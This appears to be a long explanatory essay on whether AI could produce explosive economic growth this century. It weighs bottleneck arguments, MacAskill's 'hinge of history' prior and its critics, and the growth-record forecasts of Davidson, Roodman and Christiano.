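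Benjamin Jones thinks whole economies work in much the same way. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Such progress made food so cheap that farming shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Computing has improved by more than 30% a year, but its price has plummeted too, and American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. More and more spending goes on things that are hard to improve, such as mending a broken limb or crossing town, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone to work sooner.

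The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is zero for the tasks in the clinic and higher for most others. Whenever it is below 1, total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in unlimited amounts.

Suppose all tasks start out equally important, and all but a fraction *f* of them become free. If the workers and machines displaced by automation stand idle, output rises by a factor of 1/*f* raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). If they all move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a further factor of 1/*f*. When half of the tasks become free, the results are as follows.

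| Elasticity between tasks | Output if freed workers and machines stand idle | Output if they move to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.37 | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 8 times |

Three published estimates match figures in the middle column. Charles Jones calculates that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. Benjamin Jones gets a 50% rise when half of all tasks become infinitely productive. Davidson, using an elasticity of two-thirds, gets a fourfold rise from the same change. Differences in elasticity alone can explain the gap between these estimates.

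These are all one-off gains, so the growth rate depends on how quickly they arrive. A fourfold rise means growth of 32% a year if it takes five years, and 7% a year if it takes twenty. A 19% rise over twenty years adds less than one percentage point a year.

### Bottlenecks that give way

A bottleneck limits growth only until someone removes it. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models what happens as businesses gradually automate both production and research. It estimates that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same kind of task, so the economy gains when businesses hand more tasks over to machines.

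Jones and Tonetti considered two cases for future growth. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. They call even that explosion slow, but an economy on that path would pass 30% growth before 2060. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but argues that automation will come soon enough to push it above 30% by then.

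The dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers may change. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February 2026 talk, reported a 75-year delay before explosive growth. Their published draft from late March has the 2060 date instead.

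In both of their cases growth speeds up, because automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. Bottlenecks are therefore a better reason to expect a delay than to expect 2% growth until 2100. Charles Jones draws a similar conclusion in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), where he calls faster growth "distinctly possible" and expects weak links to postpone most of the gains.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that growth could explode even if some bottlenecks never go away. Suppose AI makes 90% of tasks free, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and everyone whose work AI takes over moves to the remaining 10%. Output then rises 100-fold. If that took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year.

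The result depends heavily on the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu take a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 from research on how easily machines replace workers. But Jones and Tonetti point out that when businesses can choose which tasks to automate, this elasticity differs from the one between tasks. An elasticity of 0.2 between tasks reduces the 100-fold rise to 18-fold, or to 1.8-fold if the displaced workers stay idle.

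Some of them probably would. In the rapid scenario, the economists in Karger and colleagues' study expect the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and they attribute roughly half of that fall to AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu admit other weaknesses. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, so AI labour would be far from free without many more chips. Nobody knows what fraction of tasks would resist automation, and the gains could arrive too slowly to produce explosive growth. They still put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Davidson's 2021 estimate was lower, at more than 10%. He gave AI that could replace human workers a better than 30% chance of arriving in time, and a better than one in three chance of then causing explosive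 growth.

In his exchange with Benjamin Jones, Davidson suggested that output could rise 100-fold without new inventions if AI gave everyone the consumption of the very rich. Some people already consume more than $1 million a year, while average world output per person is about $10,000. At 30% growth a year, a 100-fold rise takes about 18 years. Jones replied that poor countries lag behind mainly because of problems such as corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no explanation of how AI would solve them. Some of what the rich buy, such as a house on a particular beach, is also scarce by nature, so AI labour could not provide it for everyone.

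Davidson had a better answer to the worry that cheap services would stop mattering. Once people had all the legal advice and therapy they wanted, AIs doing research could work on things people would still pay a lot for, such as much longer lives. That requires AI to invent new things quickly, and Jones doubts it could, because science needs experiments as well as theories. If an AI needed a bigger particle collider to test its ideas, it would have to wait for someone to build one.

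### How fast people and institutions change

Some sceptics expect AI to become extremely capable but doubt that the economy will change quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks.

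They do not treat such obstacles as fixed, and they criticise people who stop thinking once they have found one. They then ask how to make drug testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. Two of the three had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which calls all of these technologies "normal", however transformative they are.

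Benjamin Jones adds that rapid growth would make existing equipment and skills worthless. The move from horses to aeroplanes required airports, supply chains and trained pilots, and growth of 30% a year would require even larger changes within a couple of decades. Airlines, pilots, doctors and lawyers would all have strong reasons to resist these changes. His strongest evidence is that most people live in countries where consumption is at most a fifth of the level in frontier economies, although the technology to do better already exists.

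Davidson replies, as do Erdil and Besiroglu, that the rewards for adopting AI would be too large for resistance to last everywhere. Davidson argues that if a single region let AI run its economy, others would have to copy it or see it dominate world output. Erdil and Besiroglu point to England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery during the industrial revolution. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and England had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

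The English example shows that technology spreads across borders, but Jones argues that countries often fail to use it well once it arrives. Davidson's argument is stronger because it requires only one place to succeed, though that place would have to be large, or grow fast for a long time, to have much effect on GWP.

Slow adoption also lowers the growth rate, even when the eventual gain is the same. If output rose 100-fold over fifty years, growth would average 9.6% a year, far below the threshold for explosive growth. By Roodman's estimates, world output has grown about 100-fold since 1820, so the same increase would take roughly a quarter of the time.

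## Scepticism because most centuries cannot be the most important

Other sceptics argue that human history may run for thousands or even millions of centuries, and only one of them can be the most important, so anyone who concludes that it is this one has probably made a mistake. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of economic growth.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2020) gave the most careful version of the argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* The title alludes to the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that "We live during the hinge of history." MacAskill knew of two views that might support Parfit's claim. On the "Time of Perils" view, the present is unusually dangerous because people have gained the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to control it. On the "Value Lock-In" view, someone will soon invent a technology that lets them impose their values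 on the rest of history. The usual candidate is superintelligent AI.

### Influence as good done per unit of resources

MacAskill wanted to know whether people who try to do as much good as possible should spend their money now or invest it for later. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, which is a strong reason to wait unless the present offers unusually good opportunities. He therefore defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. (Expected good is the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability.)

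Influence in this sense is narrower than importance in the ordinary sense. If a hunter-gatherer's choices would have shaped the whole future but he could not have known it, he lived at a pivotal time but had little influence in this sense. A crowded century can also be more eventful than an earlier one while giving each person less influence.

He tests the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He suggests defining "very most" as the top million.

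### A prior from counting people

The prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, a principle named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under it, you reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who ever lives. In a population of *n* people, the prior probability that you are among the *m* with the most of any quality is then *m*/*n*. For example, a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland.

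The Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years. With only a billion people per century, ten thousand trillion more people could live in that time, and settling other stars would allow far more. MacAskill also gives a much more cautious figure of a hundred trillion. Even on that figure, a person's chance of being among the million most influential people is 1 in 100 million.

Raising that to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The arguments for the Time of Perils and Value Lock-In views are informal, mostly concern events that haven't happened, and had received little outside criticism by 2020. MacAskill could not see how they could provide a factor about three million times as large as the trial's.

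Much of that enormous number, though, comes from singling out a person rather than a century. Suppose a hundred trillion people live over 10,000 centuries, ten billion in each, and the million most influential all live in the same century. The chance that they live in this one is 1 in 10,000. If they do, the chance that a particular person living in it is one of them is also 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who claims only that this century is decisive, without saying who will decide it, needs a Bayes factor of about 1,100 to reach a probability of 10%.

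### Unlikely claims and "fishy" ones

A very low prior doesn't always make a claim hard to believe. If someone shuffles a pack of cards and deals them face up, the chance of getting that exact order is about 1 in 10⁶⁸. Yet looking at the cards is enough to believe they are in that order, because there is no reason to expect a mistake to produce that order rather than any other.

Now suppose the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce this order as any other, but an observer should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Even if an unshuffled pack had only a one-in-a-million chance beforehand, it is now by far the better explanation. MacAskill calls a claim like "I dealt this from a shuffled pack" fishy because another explanation, not wildly improbable in itself, would make the same evidence likely.

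People who think they are living at the hinge of history may have reasoned badly. Current events can seem more important than future ones because they are vivid and future ones are unknown. People who want more action against extinction also have a motive to believe that the risk is high. MacAskill gives the example of Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to unify China, calling it "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

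An earlier blog version, MacAskill (2019), *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, supposed that people in the decisive century would certainly see signs of it, and that people in one in a hundred other centuries would see equally convincing signs. MacAskill thought one in a hundred was conservative, since early Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars could all have looked decisive at the time. The signs then have a Bayes factor of 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to 1 in 1,000.

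This is a better argument than the one based on the number of future people, because it gives a reason to distrust the evidence as well as a low starting probability. But the factor of 100 is only a guess about evidence of a certain quality. If people in only one in ten thousand ordinary centuries could have had evidence as good as ours, the factor would be 10,000.

### Which forecasts of AI this touches

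MacAskill's prior is about how influential people are, not directly about when a technology will arrive. Farming and industry both transformed the world, but it doesn't follow that either came at the most influential time in history. AI could also transform the world this century and still leave larger decisions to later centuries. MacAskill's list of possible future hinges includes the founding of a world government and the first settlement of other solar systems.

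Karnofsky gives separate probabilities for AI's arrival and for the century's importance. Multiplying his estimates together gives the figures below.

| Claim about this century | Karnofsky's probability | Does MacAskill's prior apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives by 2100 | About 67% | Not directly |
| It arrives, and humans soon stop being the main force in world events | At least 33% | Yes, if the change settles the long-run future |
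| Both happen, and whatever takes over can create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation for billions of years | At least 17% | Yes |

The prior can still affect a forecast of AI's arrival indirectly. Suppose someone thinks this century has a 1% chance of being the most influential, but a 50% chance if transformative AI arrives during it. They cannot consistently put the chance of transformative AI this century above 2%.

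This problem is most serious for Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who think the first superintelligence could determine everything that follows. MacAskill says that anyone who finds the hinge claim hard to believe must reject their account. But their account would be wrong if superintelligence arrived soon and determined much less than they expect, or if it determined everything but arrived much later. Counting people doesn't show which is more likely. The growth-anomaly argument requires only that transformative AI arrive, so it could hold even if MacAskill is right about influence.

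### Early people are not random draws

Several commenters on MacAskill's 2019 post objected that we already know roughly where we are in history. If humanity has a vast future, people alive today are among the first, and early people may have more influence than later ones. The researcher Carl Shulman gave two reasons. First, a civilisation spread across many stars would have a far larger population, so each person's resources would count for less. Second, decisive events prevent later ones. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that civilisation dies out or settles into a permanent form, one of these will almost certainly happen within a million years, and people born after that, if there are any, will have little left to decide.

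MacAskill agrees that the small size of today's civilisation should greatly raise the probability that this century is the most important, but he doubts that it raises it far enough. People may stay mainly on Earth for tens of thousands of years, and everyone who lives in that time will be early. He also thinks living on a single planet adds less danger than it seems to. The chance of a collision with a large asteroid is about 1 in 100 million a year, and a hostile superintelligence could reach a second planet without much more difficulty. Being early is therefore a reason to favour the next few hundred centuries over the millions that might follow, but it is little reason to pick this one.

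Another commenter replied that being so early would be a surprising coincidence, and that perhaps the future is short. That may be a good reason to doubt that humanity has a vast future. But MacAskill's claim assumes a vast future, and on that assumption we are certainly early. A prior that treats us as equally likely to live at any point in history leaves out this information.

Greg Lewis, also commenting on the post, suggested comparing the present only with times to which people can pass on resources, perhaps the next thousand years. MacAskill accepts that this is the comparison that matters for deciding when to spend, but he still thinks people today are unlikely to rank first. If the comparison is between whole centuries, however, a thousand years contains only ten, so a uniform prior gives this one a 10% chance of ranking first.

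### A prior that declines over time

Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival, thought most of the argument's force came from its prior. A uniform prior requires choosing an end date for history and then treating every century before it as equally likely to be the most important. In a comment on the 2019 post, he argued for a prior that declines over time, because extinction or lock-in in one century rules out the same event in later ones.

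He illustrated this with Laplace's rule, which gives an event that has not happened in *n* periods a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century is about 1 in 2,000. But Ord prefers to measure history in lives rather than years. He estimated that about one in twenty of all the people who had ever lived were alive when he wrote, which makes the coming century more like a twentieth of history and raises the chance to about 5%. His preferred variant of the rule gives 2.5%.

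MacAskill objected that under this rule, the first person ever to live would have a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if billions were sure to follow. Ord replied that he would not use the rule for strength when the population is known, since one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. MacAskill also showed that if exactly three people ever lived, their chances of being the most influential would add up to only three-quarters, although one of them must be. That is a serious fault in a prior about people, but a decisive event might never happen, so its chances of happening at different times need not add up to 1.

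The result also depends on when the count begins. Starting with the industrial revolution, about two and a half centuries ago, gives a 22% chance for the next century, while starting with the first civilisations, 100 centuries ago, gives 1%. Ord answered that counting lives removes much of this problem, because early populations were so small. This helps when choosing between very early starting dates, but less with recent ones.

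The most damaging objection is that, under Ord's prior, the decisive event should already have happened. If we count in centuries, the prior gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without one, and Ord conceded that this "reflects poorly on the prior". MacAskill suggested that going so long without a decisive event should make us favour priors on which these events are rare. If someone starts by giving equal weight to Ord's prior and to one on which decisive events almost never happen, and counts history as 20 periods without one, the 5% falls to about 0.2%.

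Past centuries may be a poor guide, though, since nobody in them had nuclear weapons or could have built a superintelligence. Ord also objected that MacAskill's prior implies a tiny chance of extinction this century, whatever anyone learns about weapons or viruses, because a century in which humanity died out would probably be highly influential. MacAskill later clarified that his prior assumes a long future, which answers the point about extinction but not the one about lock-in.

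MacAskill and Ord agreed that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but not on how quickly the probability should decline. Ord acknowledged that this leaves neither of them with a decisive argument from priors alone. In his 2020 paper, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring. He thinks the advantages of living early should count as evidence, not as part of the prior. Counting these advantages at all matters more than which of the two ways they are counted.

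### When the future might be short

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) objected that MacAskill had assessed a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will follow us, so if we knew it was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

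Mogensen proposed replacing the actual number of future people with the expected number, which can be enormous even if extinction is quite likely. This changes the prior dramatically. If *N* is the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures, not 1 divided by the average of *N*. The average of 1/*N* depends mostly on short futures, whereas dividing 1 by the average of *N* gives a result that depends mostly on long ones.

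If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, each of them has at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. This is more than ten trillion times the prior that MacAskill gets if a trillion trillion people are to come. The chance that this generation is the most influential from now on is at least 10%, because if it is the last, no later generation can be more influential.

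Mogensen is right about the mathematics, but the example starts with a 10% chance of extinction, which a sceptic may not grant. The example also doesn't support more hopeful forecasts, because predicting that this century will launch a civilisation lasting billions of years already assumes an enormous population, unless its members are AIs that don't count as people for this purpose.

Mogensen also criticised a second argument that doesn't depend on priors, from the same paper by MacAskill. MacAskill thinks influence has been growing along with knowledge. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew of few threats to humanity's survival and held moral views that most people now reject. He argues that they would have done more good by passing their money on to us, and that for the same reason we should pass ours on to people who will know more.

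Mogensen replied that the choice depends on how spending compares with investing at each date. If the value of both has risen equally, the trend gives no reason to wait. He also found an inconsistency in MacAskill's claim that people today are more influential than anyone before them. Self-sampling gives that claim a very low prior too, since at least 100 billion people have already lived. MacAskill's second argument is about when to spend money and has almost no bearing on when AI will arrive.

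### From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000

Karnofsky counts centuries instead of people. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so the prior probability that this one is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as he thinks it might, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

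He then raises the estimate because civilisation, only about 10,000 years old, has already produced computers and begun to explore the solar system. He thinks it reasonable to expect a stable galaxy-wide civilisation to start within the next 100,000 years, or to give it a 10% chance of starting within the next 10,000. If the probability is spread evenly, either assumption gives each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it starts.

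Karnofsky puts the chance that this is the most important century at 15–30%, and he admits that 1 in 1,000 is about a hundred times too low to justify that estimate. The gap is actually 150- to 300-fold, and closing it takes a Bayes factor of roughly 180 to 430. His calculation also measures something different from MacAskill's, because a century could launch a galactic civilisation even if nobody living in it could do much to change the outcome.

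MacAskill and Karnofsky disagree less than their starting points suggest. In the 2019 post, MacAskill put the chance that this is the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1%, after allowing for how early we live, how fast the economy is growing and similar considerations. He called the range "very made-up and very unstable". Karnofsky reaches the bottom of that range before he considers growth. Their main disagreement in 2021 was therefore about how much further the remaining evidence should move their estimates. Karnofsky cited rapid growth and the short history of AI research, and MacAskill also thought growth was the strongest argument against his own position.

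### What people in the decisive century should believe

Karnofsky complains that such reasoning would mislead people who really did live in the most important century. This can be tested with MacAskill's own numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 centuries and everyone reasons as the 2019 post recommends. People in the most important century start with a prior of 1 in 10,000, see convincing signs and multiply the odds by 100, which brings them to about 1%. People in about a hundred other centuries see equally convincing signs and reach the same figure.

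That 1% is correct, because only one of the roughly 101 centuries with such signs is decisive, and the people in it cannot tell that it is theirs. They would go wrong only if they treated 1% as zero or ignored better evidence that came later. MacAskill does neither, and he wrote in the same post that even a 0.1% chance might justify spending significant resources on whatever would matter most if the claim were true.

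### MacAskill's change of view

MacAskill had moved a long way from this position by 2025. In an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years and gave two reasons for changing his mind.

One was that people who reasoned from the details of a situation had made better predictions than people who relied on long-run trends. His examples were the early spread of COVID-19, the timing of vaccines, solar power and AI progress. This is relevant to the charge of fishiness, which depended on people being bad at this kind of reasoning. But he had tracked the predictions only informally, which he regretted, and successful predictions are easier to remember than failures. He also acknowledged that superforecasters did not share many of his new views.

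The other reason was better evidence about AI. Models were doing well on tests of machine learning research, and AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which he noted can happen only once. Nobody during the Reformation could have had such evidence, though it bears on the century's importance only indirectly, through what it suggests about AI's arrival.

His view may have begun to shift earlier. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Robin Hanson attributes to him the claim that the next century or so is the most important time in human history. MacAskill is more cautious in the passage Hanson quotes, writing that by choosing wisely "we can be pivotal".

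MacAskill was more specific in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks it reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have effects that last as long as civilisation. For instance, a government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in several places and use the original to check that later versions kept the same goals. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. If so, at most two later centuries could each reduce it by as much. That is very different from a chance of 0.1–1%, although it measures how much this century will decide rather than how much good a unit of resources can do.

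MacAskill and Assadi (2026) conclude in *Beyond Existential Risk* that altruists should work on the values, institutions and distribution of power that "might be locked in during the coming century", as well as on preventing catastrophes. MacAskill has in effect reversed his argument. In 2020, he used the low prior on living at the hinge of history to cast doubt on the idea that superintelligence would soon decide everything. In 2025, he started from the likely arrival of human-level AI and concluded that much of the future may be decided this century.

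## The view that history only widens the range of possible futures

Davidson, Roodman and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who has also studied long-run growth, draw a weaker conclusion from the growth record than Karnofsky does. They think the record is a good reason to take the possibility of explosive growth seriously, but not to feel confident that it is coming.

### Davidson's three stories

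Davidson sorts forecasts of growth up to 2100 into three "stories". The standard story extends the steady frontier growth of the last 150 years, with forecasts ranging from a marked slowdown to growth of about 4% a year. The explosive growth story extends the acceleration of the last 10,000 years and predicts growth of 30% a year before 2100. Someone who accepts the ignorance story extends neither pattern, because they don't trust any explanation of either.

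According to the ignorance story, if we don't know why growth rose so much over 10,000 years, we don't know whether it will rise again. If we don't know why frontier growth then held steady, we don't know how long it will stay that way. A forecaster in this position should give some weight to steady growth, some to an explosion and some to outcomes that neither story predicts.

This forecaster doesn't know enough to rule out an explosion. To do so, they would have to show that AI able to replace human workers won't arrive in time, or reject every growth model in which such AI makes growth explode. Davidson applies the same test to people who think growth jumped only once, around the industrial revolution. They still have to explain why growth cannot jump again, and being unable to imagine a cause doesn't explain it.

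He also found that two standard econometric forecasts are less informative than they look, because both are based on models in which growth varies around a fixed long-run average. They projected average growth of about 2% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. On those figures, explosive growth is more than 25 standard deviations from the mean and so practically impossible. But fitting such a model would produce a constant average even if growth in the data were plainly accelerating.

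Long periods of steady or slow growth are not unusual either. Growth seems to have increased between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, as Davidson notes, and then slowed for about a thousand years, perhaps because of the decline of Rome. It later rose far above its earlier peak. Someone in the year 900 could have cited a much longer slowdown than ours as evidence that growth had stopped accelerating.

### Near dates and distant dates

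Davidson prefers recent data for near-term forecasts because growth in one decade usually resembles growth in the decade before. For distant forecasts, Davidson prefers the long record because data from after 1900 contain no lasting change in frontier growth. The recent data therefore cannot show how often such changes happen, which matters more the further ahead one looks.

The ignorance story has no mathematical model of its own. Roodman's model of the explosive growth story implies that world growth should already be about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual figure. Davidson built what he calls the growth multiplier model to see what happens to the explosive growth story when the forecast starts from today's growth rate and favours recent data.

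1. Divide history into periods, each just long enough for world output to grow 1.6-fold.
2. Divide the average growth rate in each period by the rate in the period before. If growth of 2% gave way to growth of 3%, the multiplier is 1.5.
3. Pick one of these past multipliers at random and multiply the latest growth rate by it. This gives the growth rate for the next period, and therefore its length.
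4. Repeat until growth passes 30% a year or the forecast ends.

The draw is more likely to pick recent multipliers. An observation's weight falls by 10% for each halving of world output going back in time. Compared with an observation from 2000, one from 1940 gets 73% of the weight, one from 1820 gets 53%, and one from 3000 BCE gets 23%.

Historically, the growth rate has risen by about 40% on average each time output has doubled. If it starts at 3.5% in 2020 and rises by exactly 40% with every doubling, it reaches 4.9% in 2040, 9.6% in 2065 and more than 30% in 2085. For the next couple of decades, this forecast is hard to distinguish from the standard story. With random draws, the date of such rapid growth varies widely, as the table shows.

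| Chance that explosive growth has begun | Roodman's model | Davidson's growth multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2093 |
| 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| 90% | 2065 | Never |

The last entry is "never" because growth never explodes in 15% of cases. Davidson doesn't take the exact dates seriously. He thinks the model shows that explosive growth could plausibly come before 2050 but could also plausibly take more than a century. He got similar results with a wide range of settings.

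The model's use of ratios to measure changes in growth matters far more than those settings. Davidson acknowledges that measuring the changes in percentage points would put the explosion much later. In Roodman's series, world output has doubled about 15 times since 5000 BCE, while growth has risen from 0.035% to about 3.5%. That is an average rise of 36% per doubling, or 0.23 percentage points. By a rough calculation, if growth keeps rising by 0.23 points per doubling, it will take about 700 years to reach 30%.

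Benjamin Jones also preferred percentage points to ratios. In reply, Davidson suggested counting only growth rates that societies had kept up through several doublings of output. That rules out the infinite ratios Jones objected to, but it doesn't show that ratios are the right measure. Davidson uses ratios because growth works this way in Roodman's model. Someone who claims not to know what drives growth can't rely on that reason. The growth multiplier model is therefore better understood as a cautious version of the explosive growth story than as a quantified version of the ignorance story.

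### Davidson's probabilities

Davidson finds the ignorance story reasonable but doesn't fully accept it. He puts more weight on a theory in which growing populations produced more ideas and AI could take over that role. His June 2021 report gives these probabilities for the growth of world output per person over the rest of the century.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Growth above 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100 | About 30% |
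| No explosion, but growth above 5% for more than twenty years | About 8% |
| Growth stays in its recent range, between 1.5% and 5% | About 25% |
| Growth falls below 1.5% | About 40% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100% because Davidson rounded them. He warns that on another day he might have put explosive growth at 15% or 60%, and in a post published eight days before the report he put it at about 25%. He is more confident that the probability is at least 10% for explosive growth driven by AI this century, and at least 25% for a world economy that by 2100 takes about 50 years to double. He concludes that the possibilities are "wide open" and that both explosion and stagnation are plausible.

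Davidson's 30% comes mostly from his views about AI. He put the chance of a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any job a top professional could do remotely, at about 45% by 2080. If such AI arrived, he thought there was an 80% chance that it would tend to make growth explode, and then a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent this. Multiplying the three gives 27%. If no such AI arrived, he gave explosive growth only a 2% chance, though he thought 5–10% would also be reasonable.

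That 2% is the part of the estimate closest to pure ignorance, since it allows for growth rising again for reasons nobody has foreseen. A crude count of past tenfold rises gives a similar figure, a one in 35 chance per century. By contrast, someone who raised the chance of a virtual worker from 45% to 90% would double the main part of the estimate, to 54%, without changing their view of the growth record. Davidson does not dismiss explosive growth because of that record, but how likely he thinks it is depends largely on forecasts of AI.

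### "Maybe, maybe not"

Christiano described his view in a 2020 discussion with the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who doubted that growth had accelerated smoothly before the industrial revolution. Christiano replied that this criticism would matter more to him if he thought growth models made a near-term takeoff very likely. He took something closer to "maybe, maybe not" from the historical record, and he didn't see how losing the argument about smooth acceleration would change that.

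Christiano still considered this a large change of mind. Many people assume, often without saying so, that the future will be like the recent past, and he said he might otherwise take that assumption very seriously. Once he gave it up, he also mostly stopped accepting the argument that this can't be the most important century because most centuries aren't. He then looked at what was happening in AI rather than making a forecast from the growth charts.

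Although Christiano said "maybe, maybe not", he did have an opinion about the direction growth would take. He had written that growth had been slowing for forty years but that "the smart money" was on it eventually speeding up again. He stood by this as his single most likely outcome, while agreeing that any particular version of it was unlikely. He also agreed that nobody should trust the dates from Roodman's model, and pointed out that Roodman didn't either.

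Christiano suggested testing the rule that the wait for a significant acceleration in growth tends to be a small multiple of the time the economy currently takes to double. One would choose a moment in history, look a few doublings ahead and check whether growth had risen. World output now doubles about every 20 years, so the rule would make an acceleration likely this century. But output doubled almost four times between 1950 and 2019, and growth was no faster at the end than at the beginning. That record is compatible with the rule if "small" means five or six, but the rule would fail if growth stayed steady until 2100.

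### A little weight on an extreme forecast

Roodman begins with the conventional forecast that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He calls this the inside view because it uses the details of the present situation. He compares it with an outside view, a forecast based on how often and how much growth has changed in the past. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that adding an outside view makes forecasts more accurate. Roodman wants to use the long record to challenge the conventional forecast without replacing it.

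Taken literally, Roodman's outside view would replace the conventional forecast. His model fits most of the long historical record well and implies that an explosion of growth by 2100 is almost certain. But he describes his expectations as "black swan-style". The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean a rare event with enormous effects that people had little reason to expect from experience. Roodman's model gives a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which extreme outcomes are far more likely than under a normal distribution. He argues that mixing even a tiny amount of this model into a conventional forecast of stagnation noticeably raises the odds of extreme outcomes.

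Suppose a forecaster gives the conventional view 95% of the weight and Roodman's model 5%. On the conventional view, growth of 2.5% a year would make world output in 2100 about six times today's. Adding Roodman's model moves the median forecast only slightly, to what was the 53rd percentile of the conventional one, but it raises the chance of explosive growth by 2100 from almost nothing to nearly 5%. If explosive growth made output 10,000 times larger before it hit some limit, the average forecast for 2100 would rise from six times today's output to about 500 times.

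Without a limit, the average would be infinite however little weight the forecaster gave the model. Roodman mentions this, but physical limits rule it out in practice. Including the model does raise the chance of an explosion, but by an amount that depends almost entirely on the weight the forecaster chose. Because Roodman's model treats an explosion as nearly certain, giving it 5% of the weight produces a chance of about 5%, and giving it 0.1% produces about 0.1%. The argument shows why a forecaster shouldn't give the model zero weight, but a sceptic could accept the argument and still put the chance of explosive growth at one in a thousand.

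The extremes also include disaster. In another version of his model, Roodman assumed that sunlight slowly replenishes natural resources and economic activity uses them up. Growth again accelerated, about a thousand years earlier than it otherwise would have, but then it exhausted the resources and output fell to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, and notes that the model leaves out people's ability to change course, for example by switching to cleaner energy. But it persuaded him that the models are better at showing instability than direction, and he writes that "the credible range of future paths is indeed wide."

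### Where they part from Karnofsky

Davidson, Roodman and Christiano agree with Karnofsky that 150 years of steady growth cannot settle what happens by 2100, and that a forecast's strangeness is not enough reason to reject it. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

They are more cautious about which way growth will go. Karnofsky doubts that gradual stagnation is the most likely future. Davidson makes slow growth the most likely of his four outcomes, and Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that every acceleration is already behind us. Christiano is closer to Karnofsky because he expects growth to speed up eventually, but he doesn't use the historical record to argue that this will happen soon.

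They also distinguish removing an objection to a forecast from giving evidence for it. Davidson wrote his report partly to check Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. If economists had strong grounds to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100, Cotra's forecast would have to be wrong. He concluded that they had none. This removed the objection to her 80% figure without making the figure any more likely to be right. His own estimates for AI remained well below hers.

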